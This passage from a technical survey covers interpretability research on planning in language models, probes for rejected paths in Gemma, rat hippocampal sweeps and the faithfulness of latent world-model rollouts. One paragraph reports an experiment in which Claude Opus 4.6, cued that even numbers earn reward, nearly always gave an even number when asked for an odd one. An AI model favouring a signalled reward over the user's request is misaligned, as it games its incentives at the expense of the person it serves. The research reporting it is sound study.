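| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Ma and Rui traced the newline effect in Gemma-3-27B mainly to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They ranked heads by how strongly the newline attended to the first line's last word, then patched the highest-ranked ones together. Patching the top three had almost no effect, but patching the top five produced the substituted rhyme in 46% of samples. A stricter version, which changed only what the heads read from that last word, produced it in 57% of samples, or 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's whole activation. Patching randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect. The five heads appear to copy the rhyme to the newline, where later tokens read it.

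Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B store information about the rhyme at the newline, but they take the rhyme from the last word of the first line. If Ma and Rui had relied on probes alone, all three of the largest models would have seemed to keep a plan at the newline. A test of whether a model uses such information therefore has to specify where the information is as well as what it is, and a negative result at the newline does not show that these models never plan. The 63% does not by itself show that Gemma-3-27B writes its line towards the rhyme, because the patching prompts already included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme at the end. A model that used the rhyme only when producing the last word, by reading it from the newline, could have passed the test.

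### Other tests of rhyme planning

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models for what they call forward planning, where an earlier position encodes some property of a later word, and backward planning, where the model uses that information to choose the words in between. To change the rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged the activations over lines ending in each sound and added the difference between the two averages, as a steering vector, at a single token. Steering at the first line's last word changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The Gemma3 27B result agrees with Ma and Rui's.

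One test for backward planning takes a second line that a model has written, removes its last word and the whole first line, and has the model supply the last word again. The shortened prompt has no earlier line to rhyme with, so if the model still tends to produce the original sound, the rest of the line must lead towards it. Every model produced the original sound more often than chance, and lines steered towards a new sound led to it about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one. In one case, steering Gemma2 9B towards "-ight" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". These results are better evidence that models write towards a rhyme than a change in the last word alone, and they hold even for models that make little use of the newline.

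Maar and colleagues also prevented later tokens in Gemma3 27B from attending to the newline. The model still planned well, and failed only when they also blocked attention to the first line's last word. Patching the newline can redirect the rhyme, but the model doesn't need the newline because it can also get the rhyme from the word itself.

Studies that look for specific words in smaller models find less planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, count a feature as planning only if it encodes a later token and suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and makes the later token disappear. Given the line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met these conditions. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, which suggests improvisation.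 But the same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In code to sort a list by its second element, it wrote a comma partly because of a feature for the index "1" that it would write eight tokens later. With that feature suppressed, it closed the bracket instead and never wrote the "1".

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found planning over very short distances in Qwen3 models of up to 14B parameters. For example, features for "accountant" made a model write "an" rather than "a". In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

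Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, injected rhyme features into Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one example, the probability of "around" rose from about five in 100 million to 46%, but only when the features were injected at the last token of the prompt. Only the rhyme word remained to be written at that point, and any model must encode its next word just before writing it, so the example is weak evidence of planning. Jacopin first presented the findings as a replication of the Claude result, then added a correction in July 2026 stating that the newline has no causal effect in these two models.

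The studies disagree partly because they count different things as planning. Maar and colleagues average over many lines, so their measure can detect a slight tendency towards a sound, while Nainani and colleagues require features that represent one particular word and visibly change the text. A small model could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

### Reading words the model may say later

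In most of these experiments, the researcher decides in advance which word or sound to look for. Two methods published in 2026 instead produce a description of whatever an activation contains. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which sums up the average effect of the remaining layers in one matrix for each layer:

*J* = average of (change in the final-layer activation at position *t*′) / (small change in this layer's activation at position *t*)

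The average covers all pairs of positions with *t*′ at or after *t*, over a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by *J* and then applying the model's output layer gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones this activation would make the model more likely to output in an average context.

The researchers gave a Claude model the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they swapped the activation components for "fight" and "light", the ending became "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme influenced the word before it. However, the researchers made the swap at every token position, so the experiment does not show that the plan is located at the newline.

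The method assumes that small changes have roughly proportional effects and that an average over many contexts is informative about the present one. The average may therefore miss a state that leads to a word only in unusual circumstances. It also combines all later positions, so a high score for "fight" does not show whether the word is due next or twenty tokens later. The basic lens has no entries for phrases or for words that span several tokens.

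It can also miss information that is not in a form the model could put into words. When a Claude model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Exchanging the components for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the question was how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the same exchange changed the answer from 46 to 65. Conversely, a word in the lens may not be one that the model is going to write. Told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, a model copied the sentence, and the lens showed "orange". (Researchers have also used the lens to look for signs that a model treats a statement as false.)

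Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) made two copies of the language model they were studying. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short text about it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction, on the assumption that a text must describe what an activation contains if the activation can be rebuilt from it.

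The method produced a text that repeatedly mentioned a rabbit when applied to Claude Opus 4.6 at the newline after "grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the reconstructor on both versions and used the difference as a steering vector. Adding this vector at the newline with enough strength stopped the model from ending with "rabbit" and made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, although it reliably produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. Because the edited text contained "mouse", the vector may promote that word rather than alter a plan.

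The verbalizer's early training is another reason for caution. Before the reconstruction stage, it learned from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written when asked what a language model would use to predict the next part of a text, so it already tended to describe likely continuations. If an activation contains traces of "carrot" and "grab it", the verbalizer may infer "rabbit" from them even if the model under study has not, which is again the problem of the overly capable probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer more than the activation encodes, and that a language model given the full prompt would probably do well on the tests they used to evaluate the explanations.

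The explanations also contain errors. One for the carrot couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that isn't in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading the explanations for their themes and checking them by independent methods. The explanations can also be incomplete, since the reconstructions captured only 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Each explanation covers one position at one layer, so it may miss a plan spread over several tokens or held at another layer.

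### Future outputs and future events

The model that encodes "rabbit" at the end of the line will also write it, so the word is a future output rather than a future event such as rain in Oslo tomorrow, which a language model can only predict. Suppose the Jacobian lens shows "rain" before a model writes the word in a weather forecast. Even if swapping "rain" for "snow" changed the text, that would not show that the model had estimated the chance of rain, since it might only have been about to write a word that is common in forecasts.

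In the first stage of training, a language model predicts text that already exists. When it reads the first line of someone else's couplet, the rhyme word is an outside event, and a state for "rabbit" at the newline can only be a forecast of that writer's choice. When the model writes the second line itself, the word is its own output, and the same state helps produce it. The activation at the newline depends only on the text up to that point, so it is identical in both cases for the same prompt. The state therefore can't be classified as a forecast or an intention from the activation alone.

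An output can also cause an event, as when a software agent writes a command that deletes a file. The deletion happens outside the model and may fail, so a state that represents the command doesn't necessarily represent the deletion.

To show that a state concerns an event, an experiment has to separate the event from the words of the answer. It could ask whether it will rain and then whether it will stay dry, so that the same expectation requires opposite answers, and check which of the two the state follows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to this when they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after a system prompt had indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even one. They edited the explanation at a token in the system prompt, changing "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became more common than under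 random steering, although the edit did not name a number for the model to say. The behaviour was fragile and did not recur through Anthropic's public interface. The edit may also have changed only the model's representation of a rule already in its prompt, rather than an expectation of a coming reward.

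## Searching for the path a model did not choose

A model usually writes the rhyme word it encodes early, so the encoding may simply be preparation for writing that word. A representation of a path the model rejects cannot be explained this way. The chess network Leela can encode two competing lines of play, but it is less clear whether language models do anything similar. Sion looked for a rejected path in the activations of Google's Gemma-4-31B and did not detect it in the best-controlled test. However, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models trained to find paths keep information about valid paths they leave unused.

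### Forward sweeps in the rat hippocampus

Sion took the idea from neuroscience. A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire mainly when the animal is at a particular location. Researchers can decode a location from the cells' activity, and sometimes it differs from the rat's actual location. In 2007 Johnson and Redish reported that as rats approached a difficult junction, the decoded location moved ahead of the animal, sometimes along one path and then the other. The rats seemed to be trying out both options before choosing.

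Later work complicates this interpretation. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* (Comrie, Frank and Kay, 2022) notes that activity alternating between the two paths does not reliably predict which way the rat will turn. It is fairly clear which paths the activity represents, but it might be a memory of an earlier run rather than a possible future one, or it might not refer to any time at all.

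The alternation also occurs away from junctions. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (Vollan, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from rats looking for scattered food in an open arena. About eight times a second, the decoded location swept outwards from the animal, usually alternating between left and right. Some sweeps entered places that the rats had never visited and could not reach, and sweeps continued during REM sleep. Alternation at a junction may therefore be one case of a general way of sampling the surroundings.

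Newer evidence again connects the sweeps to choice. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, used a maze that separates the direction of the goal from the directions a rat faces and moves. The sweeps tended to point towards the remembered goal, more strongly so before correct choices. This correlation, found in five rats, does not establish that the sweeps guide the choice.

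The analogy with a language model is loose, because a transformer's layers are steps in a computation, not moments in an animal's deliberation. Sion's experiments tested only whether the activations just before the model answers contain information about a state on the branch it does not choose, so they could not have detected a sweep as such.

### The first test

Each of Sion's worlds is a small graph that the prompt describes as a list of rules. For example, action A might lead through states P1, P2 and P3 to an end state worth 9, while action B leads through Q1, Q2 and Q3 to one worth 2. The real labels are arbitrary and do not reveal the branch. The model answers only "A" or "B". Three other models did little better than guessing on short branches, but Gemma got all 60 short problems and 48 of 60 longer ones right. Sion analysed only the worlds in which Gemma chose correctly.

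The original target was the end state of the rejected branch. Before recording any activations, Sion checked 300 pilot worlds and found that this state always had the smallest reward in the prompt. A decoder could therefore find it by picking the smallest reward, without following any path. Sion replaced it with the state two steps along the rejected branch, Q2 in the example. A program could still find this state by tracing the rules backwards from the smallest reward, so a successful probe would not show that the model had worked forwards along the branch.

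The probe had much the same form as the one that found Leela's third move. It compared the activation just before the answer with a vector for each of the six intermediate states' labels, and chose the label with the highest score. Sion tested it on pairs of worlds that had the same best action but differed in the rejected branch. The probe had to be right in both worlds, and independent guesses would do that for about 2.8% of pairs (1/6 × 1/6).

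Sion preregistered the probe and success criterion for this test, then evaluated the probe once on held-out data. Across 293 pairs, the probe's paired accuracy was 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's answer, but no activations, reached 0.195 without tracing any paths. The probe had to beat four baselines to meet the criterion, but it beat only one, which scored zero.

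We can conclude little about the rejected branch from this result, because the probe also failed on much easier targets. It could not reliably identify even the first state on the chosen branch, which is given directly in the prompt. Simple linear probes, by contrast, could decode the model's choice from the activations with at least 0.97 accuracy. The problem was the label vectors, which Sion had taken from the model's input embeddings. A label's input embedding is the same wherever the label appears, so it contains no information about the label's place in the graph.

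### Elimination and cues in the labels

Sion next replaced each fixed vector with the model's activation at the point where a rule in the prompt leads to that label. With these contextual vectors, the best probe found the state on the rejected branch in both worlds for 68.8% of pairs. This looked like a great improvement, but Sion had tried many versions on the same development data, so the result was not confirmatory.

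However, a decoder could do better without detecting the rejected state. Only two states lie two steps from the start, P2 on the chosen branch and Q2 on the other. A control that identified P2 and then answered with the remaining state scored 0.818. This doesn't prove that the probe used elimination, but the probe's accuracy can't show that the model represented Q2 separately from P2.

The new label vectors also contained cues of their own. The model computes them after reading part of the graph, so they can reflect a label's branch and its distance from the start. A linear control that used the model's choice and these vectors, but not the activation before the answer, scored 0.571. An earlier control, which had as many parameters as the probe, scored only 0.403, so matching the number of parameters had not made the comparison fair.

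More data would not have solved either problem. Sion had prepared a second confirmatory test but suspended it and redesigned the worlds.

### Matched worlds

In the new design, the rejected branch splits in two. One continuation, X, leads to a reward, and the other, Y, leads to a dead end after the same number of steps. The paired world swaps these outcomes but keeps everything on the chosen branch the same, so identifying the chosen path no longer reveals the answer. Sion also lengthened the dead ends because the number of times a label appeared had initially revealed which continuation reached the reward.

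To remove the cues in the label vectors, Sion put the rules that differ between the two worlds after the places where the probe reads X and Y. An activation depends only on the text up to its own position, so the vectors for X and Y have to be identical in both worlds. Sion confirmed that they matched bit for bit.

A decoder that sees only these unchanged inputs cannot be right more than half the time:

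1. The correct answer is X in one world and Y in its partner.
2. In both worlds, the decoder receives the same model choice, the same two labels and the same two label vectors.
3. A decoder without randomness must give the same answer to the same inputs, so it answers X in both worlds or Y in both.
4. Either answer is right in one world and wrong in the other, which gives an accuracy of 0.5 over any number of pairs.

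Random guessing doesn't raise the decoder's expected accuracy above 0.5. If the decoder answers X with probability *p* in each world, it gets *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 answer out of two right on average. Accuracy reliably above 0.5 would therefore require information from outside these inputs, such as the activation before the answer. Such accuracy would not show that the model had simulated the rejected path, because the full prompts still differ and the activation could reflect that difference in other ways.

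Sion also had to correct the statistical test. The original plan counted a pair as a success only if both answers were right, and assumed a chance rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But a decoder that always gives opposite answers in the two worlds, and assigns them at random, will get both right in half of the pairs. In a simulation of such a decoder, the original rule produced a false discovery every time. Sion instead compared accuracy per world with 0.5, and used a significance test that treated each family of related worlds as a unit.

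Accuracy was at chance in the first attempt, but the probe again failed a basic check. Sion then added training data and chose a layer by its performance on that check. The resulting probe identified the first state on the chosen branch among twelve candidates with 0.886 accuracy, and identified which continuation of that branch reached the reward with 0.756 accuracy. For the rejected branch, accuracy was 0.521 across 141 families (*p* = 0.18, 95% interval 0.480 to 0.557).

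When the changed rules came before the labels, so that the label vectors could differ between the worlds, accuracy on the rejected branch rose to 0.703, while the best of three controls reached 0.517. This suggests that the probe needed both the label vectors and the activation before the answer. The controls may have been too weak, because Sion ran them after seeing the results and trained them on a mixture of world types. Even so, the study found some evidence of information about the rejected branch.

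### What the contrasts can establish

Sion sets out four experimental contrasts for studying representations of possible futures:

| Contrast | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative specificity | Changes the unchosen continuation while keeping the choice and other properties as fixed as possible | The signal follows that alternative |
| Reconstruction resistance | Compares the probe with decoders given only the prompt, the choice or the label vectors, and with controls of matched capacity | The simpler decoders tested do not explain the signal |
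| Prospective computation | Varies how much search the task requires and measures changes in the internal states | The evidence is compatible with a particular way of computing the future path |
| Causal intervention | Alters the representation of a possible future and measures the predicted effects | The representation contributes to behaviour, provided the intervention is selective |

Sion tested only for alternative specificity and reconstruction resistance, which concern what information the model represents. The study included no causal intervention, so even a clear positive result would not have shown whether the model used that information.

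The null result is also limited by where and how Sion looked. Gemma might store the information at an earlier token, or in a form this kind of probe cannot read. It might also have used the information earlier and discarded it before the final token, since choosing between A and B requires comparing the rewards but not remembering which intermediate state led to each one. The successful checks on the chosen branch show that the probe can detect some information about paths, but it could still miss some representations of a rejected path.

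There might also be a small effect that the data were too limited to reveal. Sion estimated that if the true accuracy were about 0.52, a new test with 600 families would detect the difference from chance only about 35% of the time. Sion did not run that test, so the accuracy of 0.521 is an exploratory result.

In 26 families where the label vectors for the chosen continuations were also identical, accuracy on the chosen branch was 0.712. The contrast with the rejected branch suggests that the path Gemma chooses may be easier to read. But Sion selected this small group after the fact, and the two branches did not appear under the same conditions, so testing the difference requires a new experiment.

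### Unused paths that were also correct

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models about the size of the smallest GPT-3 to find a path through a graph. Each prompt lists the connections between numbered nodes in random order, and the model writes a route from node 1 to node 2. Every graph contains two correct routes and at least one decoy of the same length that never reaches node 2. The routes share no intermediate nodes. The researchers test whether the model's activations carry more information about the correct route it does not write than about a decoy.

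The researchers avoided probes because a probe may learn to work out the answer itself. They trained a separate network to compress the activations from all prompt positions and several layers into one of 256 codes, without telling it which routes were correct. They then estimated the mutual information between the code and a route, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

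*I*(code; route) = sum of *p*(code, route) × log [*p*(code, route) / (*p*(code) × *p*(route))]

The sum runs over all combinations of codes and routes. If code and route are independent, every logarithm is zero, so the sum is zero. In models trained on ordinary next-token prediction, the code carried 7.60 times as much information about the alternative as about the decoy when each route had two intermediate nodes, and 1.45 times as much when each had four. For models trained to predict several tokens ahead, the ratios were 6.29 and 1.82. The short and long graphs required different estimates of mutual information, so path length may not be the only reason the ratio fell.

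A ratio above one also does not show how much information there is, since both quantities could be small. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use the measure only for comparisons and apply it to averages over many prompts. They did not change the codes to see whether the models would write different routes.

Comparing the alternative with a decoy rules out the simplest explanation, that the activations merely record every node in the prompt, but cues from the graph's structure could still produce the difference. Node 2 has two neighbours, one on each correct route, and no decoy is connected to it. A network that recorded only these neighbours would carry more information about the alternative than about the decoy, even if it had traced neither route. This cue would identify one of the two intermediate nodes on a short route but only one of the four on a long route, which may also help explain the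 lower ratio.

The tasks also give the models different reasons to represent an alternative. In the path-finding task, training accepts the unused route as a correct answer too, so to predict the next token well, the model must give both routes some probability before it writes its first step. Gemma's rejected branch was the worse option, and its intermediate states were never possible answers. A network could easily represent several answers it might give without representing the details of an option it has ruled out.

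The two measurements also cover different parts of the network. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues summarised activations from the whole prompt, including those where the model read the nodes of the unused route. Sion's strictest test held the label vectors fixed and measured what the activation before the answer added. Both results could be correct if information about alternatives stays near the labels and does not reach the final token. Sion's higher accuracy when the label vectors could vary is consistent with this.

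Giving Sion's matched worlds two equally good actions would help separate these explanations. If the unchosen continuation then became readable just before the answer, the studies' results probably differ because of whether the alternative was a possible answer. If reading it stayed at chance accuracy, the difference would more likely come from where the studies took their measurements.

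## Observed and imagined states in latent world models

A latent world model turns each observation, usually an image, into a vector called the latent state, and learns to predict how that vector changes after an action. An agent can then try out actions on predicted, or imagined, states before it acts. A program decides when the model imagines, so the researcher knows where the imagined paths are, whereas Sion had to search Gemma's activations for a path that the model may never have followed. It is less clear whether observed and imagined states can be told apart from their vectors alone, or how closely the imagined states match the world.

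### From observation to rollout

One widely used design is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), the core of the Dreamer family of agents. In the notation of Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, a time step *t* uses these operations:

memory: *h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁)

latent state with an observation: *z*ₜ drawn from *q*(*z* | *h*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

latent state without one: *ẑ*ₜ drawn from *p*(*z* | *h*ₜ)

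The model first updates its memory *h* from the previous memory, latent state and action. If there is a new observation *x*, an encoder combines it with the memory to infer the latent state, called the posterior. Otherwise the model predicts the latent state from the memory alone, which gives the prior. During training it computes both. As *ELVIS* (2026) explains, the training objective favours accurate observation reconstructions, accurate reward predictions, and agreement between prior and posterior.

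To make the model imagine, the program stops supplying observations. The model predicts *ẑ*ₜ, uses it in place of *z*ₜ to update the memory, predicts the next state from that memory, and so on. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, call this kind of rollout "fully open loop", since no real observation corrects it. Each prediction is a random draw, so rollouts from the same starting point can differ. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), which introduced the IRIS world model, shows four rollouts from one frame of the game *Kung Fu Master*. Only the player is visible in that frame, and the rollouts differ in the types and number of opponents that appear.

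### The probability that a door is open

A smaller example shows what observation and prediction each do to a belief state, in this case the probability that a door is open. Suppose that the door stays as it is with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise changes, and that a sensor reports its state correctly 80% of the time. We start from even odds, get one "open" reading and then go two steps without looking:

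after the reading: (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

after one unobserved step: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

after a second: 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.692

Here 0.74 is a prediction, but a worse sensor, right only 74% of the time, would have given the same number after one reading, starting from even odds. The two cases can't be told apart from the number alone, and the next prediction is 0.692 in both. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) restates the general result that, if the rules of the environment are known, an exact belief state is enough to predict future observations and choose the best actions. A perfect predictor would therefore gain nothing from recording whether its belief came from an observation, but an imperfect one might, because a belief several steps old depends more heavily on rules the model may have learned badly.

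An RSSM also draws samples, so the door may be open in one rollout and closed in another, with each state as definite as a reading from a perfect sensor. The 0.74 probability then appears only as the share of rollouts in which the door is open.

Transformers can learn belief states without any component designed for them. With three hidden states instead of two, a belief is a point in a triangle, and each observation moves it to another point. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Riechers and colleagues (2024) generated sequences from a three-state process whose possible beliefs form a fractal in that triangle. They trained a transformer with four layers and 64 numbers per activation to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from its final-layer activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. When they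 shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone did not produce the fractal.

A belief state can contain more than the next prediction requires, since two beliefs may agree about the next symbol but differ about later ones. In other experiments, Shai and colleagues found that the beliefs were spread over earlier layers, and they suggest that the last layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next symbol. They tested whether the transformer represents the beliefs, but not whether it updates them as probability theory requires. All their examples are far smaller than natural language.

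### Whether a state shows its origin

The RSSM's equations contain no label for whether a state was observed or imagined. The memory update receives an inferred *z* or a predicted *ẑ* through the same input, and the program running the model determines which one it gets. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) describes inference and imagination as two modes of one model. Observed and imagined states are even closer in IRIS, which converts each image into 16 tokens and predicts the tokens of the next image. If an imagined frame has the same tokens as a real one and follows the same history, it produces exactly the same activations in the transformer.

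Any sign of whether a state was observed or imagined would therefore have to be a by-product, such as a statistical difference between predicted and inferred states. In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) found such a difference in older recurrent networks that generate sequences. During ordinary training, these networks receive the true previous element at every step, but when generating, they receive their own output. In a voice-synthesis network, the hidden states from the two conditions occupied distinct regions of a two-dimensional plot after 500 steps. Lamb and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell the conditions apart and trained the generating network to prevent this, after which the regions largely overlapped.

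Such a difference may reflect content rather than origin, because after 500 generated steps the sound may no longer resemble a real voice. A better test would compare observed and imagined states with the same content, check whether a probe could still separate them, and then alter the difference to find out whether that changes how the network processes the state. No one appears to have published this test for an RSSM.

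In the closest experiment, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained a probe to detect obstacles from a driving model's posterior states, then applied the same probe to its imagined states. They used 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random obstacle case above a random clear one (guessing gives 0.5). The AUC was 0.85 on posterior states, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after fifteen. The agent avoided all 28 obstacles in its main trials when it received the obstacle's coordinates separately, but none without those coordinates and the mechanisms that used them.

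Kwon and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the transition model, which they think loses the obstacle as it predicts. But they trained the probe only on posterior states, so it may work less well on prior ones. They reply that a fixed difference between the two kinds of state would lower the score once, but the score keeps falling. That is a fair answer for the later steps but not for the first, which accounts for over 40% of the drop. They also had no obstacle labels for the imagined steps, and the correct label could change as the imagined car moves. The results all come from one trained model, and they show that imagined states can lose content, but not that these states carry a mark distinguishing them from observed ones.

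A different kind of record may exist in the memory itself. Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, studied small versions of DreamerV3 on three control tasks and asked whether the memory reflects recent surprise, measured by how far the posterior differed from the prior. A probe's output on the cart-and-pole task closely followed a running count of surprising steps:

count at *t* = sum over past steps *i* of 0.95ⁱ × (1 if step *t* − *i* was more surprising than the median, otherwise 0)

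This count explained 80% of the variation in the probe's output, compared with 52% for the current surprise alone. On the other two tasks it explained 86% and 26%. Aadithiyan removed the corresponding direction from the memory, which lowered the probe's score much more than removing random directions did. An immediate fall is almost inevitable, since the edit deletes what the probe reads. The edit also changed decisions about when to request a real observation in three of five training runs, but it had no clear effect on the accuracy of the next prediction in any of them. Even if the model uses this count, the count measures how well past predictions matched observations, not whether the present state is itself a prediction.

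### What probes find in IRIS and DIAMOND

Most evidence on the content of latent states comes from observed frames. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained linear probes on IRIS and on DIAMOND, a world model that generates each frame by gradually removing noise. The probes used 10,000 frames from each of the Atari games *Breakout* and *Pong*. Zhang took the true positions from the console's memory and scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

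In *Breakout*, the probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, and its vertical position with 0.58 and 0.57. In *Pong*, the best linear scores for the ball were 0.97 and 0.98. Linear probes on the raw pixels of *Breakout* did worse than guessing the average ball position, so the models had made that information easier to read. They did not make the paddle and the score easier to read, since a linear probe could already read both from the pixels almost perfectly.

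In IRIS, probes of the component that turns images into tokens already gave 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that predicts the future added only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer handles change over time, which probes for positions in single frames would miss. The ball's next position depends on its velocity as well as its current position, as with the point moving along a line.

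Zhang also added multiples of the probe directions to the activations in one IRIS layer. Larger additions changed the predicted tokens more, with correlations of about 0.97. This supports the claim that the directions affect the output, but any sufficiently large disturbance might do the same, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also captures only how much the predictions changed. To show that the model uses these directions in the sense of the Sokoban experiments, one would need to shift the ball's encoded position to the left and find that the model predicts frames with the ball further left.

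### High reward without accurate rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested imagined states directly. They call a latent world model faithful if two routes lead to the same place. One route lets the real environment take a step and then encodes the result, while the other encodes the present and lets the model predict the step. The latent state must also preserve the full physical state, since a model that mapped everything to one constant would pass the first condition. They measure the first condition by latent rollout consistency (LRC):

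LRC after *H* steps = R² between the latent state inferred from the real observations up to step *H* and the latent state predicted *H* steps ahead

A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3 and two other designs, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple simulated tasks: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a two-joint arm. They trained four copies of each model for every task, both from images and from the exact physical state. They then gave the models the recorded actions from 1,000 new episodes and compared each rollout with what actually happened.

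Reward is a poor guide to the accuracy of a model's rollouts. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could earn high rewards from images although their rollouts soon became inaccurate. On the cart-and-pole task, TD-MPC2's LRC after ten steps was 97.4% with the physical state as input but 29.6% with images. LeWM's LRC with images was 96.7% after ten steps, but it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 from the physical state, because the task requires planning over longer periods.

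One explanation is that TD-MPC2 also learns which actions are good and how valuable each state is, so it does not depend on its rollouts alone. To test this, the researchers removed those components and planned with the latent dynamics only. Versions with high LRC did as well as before, but the image-based versions for the pendulum and the cart and pole, whose LRC was near zero, did much worse. Their good behaviour had come largely from the removed components, which is a little like how the Sokoban agent plans without an explicit world model.

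Part of the problem was velocity, which probes recovered with errors of 3–22%, relative to a control with shuffled targets, compared with 0–7% for position in most conditions. A single image does not show velocity, so the models must infer it from several. When the researchers supplied the true velocities at the start of each rollout, TD-MPC2's ten-step LRC rose from 29.6% to 80.8%. DreamerV3 did not improve, perhaps because the velocity reached its posterior but not its prior.

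A low LRC doesn't always mean that the model has learned the wrong dynamics. In a simulation with exact dynamics and a slightly faulty encoder, LRC fell sharply while reward could stay high, because the rollout amplified the initial error. The abstract's claim that none of the models solves its task by modelling the environment faithfully is also overstated, since LeWM, when given the physical state, solved the cart-and-pole task with an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps. The negative finding is much stronger for models that learn from images.

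### Errors that grow unnoticed

A small error at each step can become a large one over a rollout, because every prediction starts from the last. If each step adds an error of at most ε and the earlier errors neither grow nor shrink, the state is off by up to *t*ε after *t* steps. An agent that adds up predicted rewards over *H* steps can then accumulate an error proportional to

ε + 2ε + … + *H*ε = ε*H*(*H* + 1)/2

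The error bound is 55ε for ten steps and 210ε for twenty. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound that also grows quadratically with the horizon, although errors in the reward model add up only linearly. These are worst cases, and real errors can partly cancel.

Agents often judge how reliable a prediction is by using an ensemble, a group of separately trained predictors, and treating disagreement between them as a sign of error. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that this disagreement can shrink as a rollout becomes less accurate. They studied 50-step rollouts in RSSMs trained on four simulated control tasks. Rollouts that began in unfamiliar states tended to move towards familiar regions of the latent space, where the predictors agreed even though the predicted physical state had diverged from the real one. If high rewards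 were common in those regions, the model also predicted too much reward. The evidence for this movement towards familiar regions comes mainly from plots, and Berger and colleagues treat it as an observation rather than a firm conclusion. In Lamb's voice network, by contrast, generated states left the familiar region, so a detector of unfamiliar states might identify imagined states there but miss them in the RSSMs.

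In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect individual wrong predictions. They used an existing world model that represents an image as 196 patches, and tested it in two navigation environments, Wall and PointMaze. They added noise to real next states and trained a second network to estimate, given the current state, the direction back towards a valid next state. When this network is applied to the world model's prediction, a large correction suggests that the predicted state could not follow from the current one. The network needs no examples labelled as errors, and the correction for each patch shows where the error is.

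The detector separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUC of 0.80 in Wall and 0.69 in PointMaze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simpler method. A prediction counted as incorrect if its error was above the median, so these scores do not measure how well the detector finds impossible scenes. The detector located errors better in PointMaze, because they were concentrated there. Late in a rollout, the most suspicious fifth of the patches contained over 80% of the total error.

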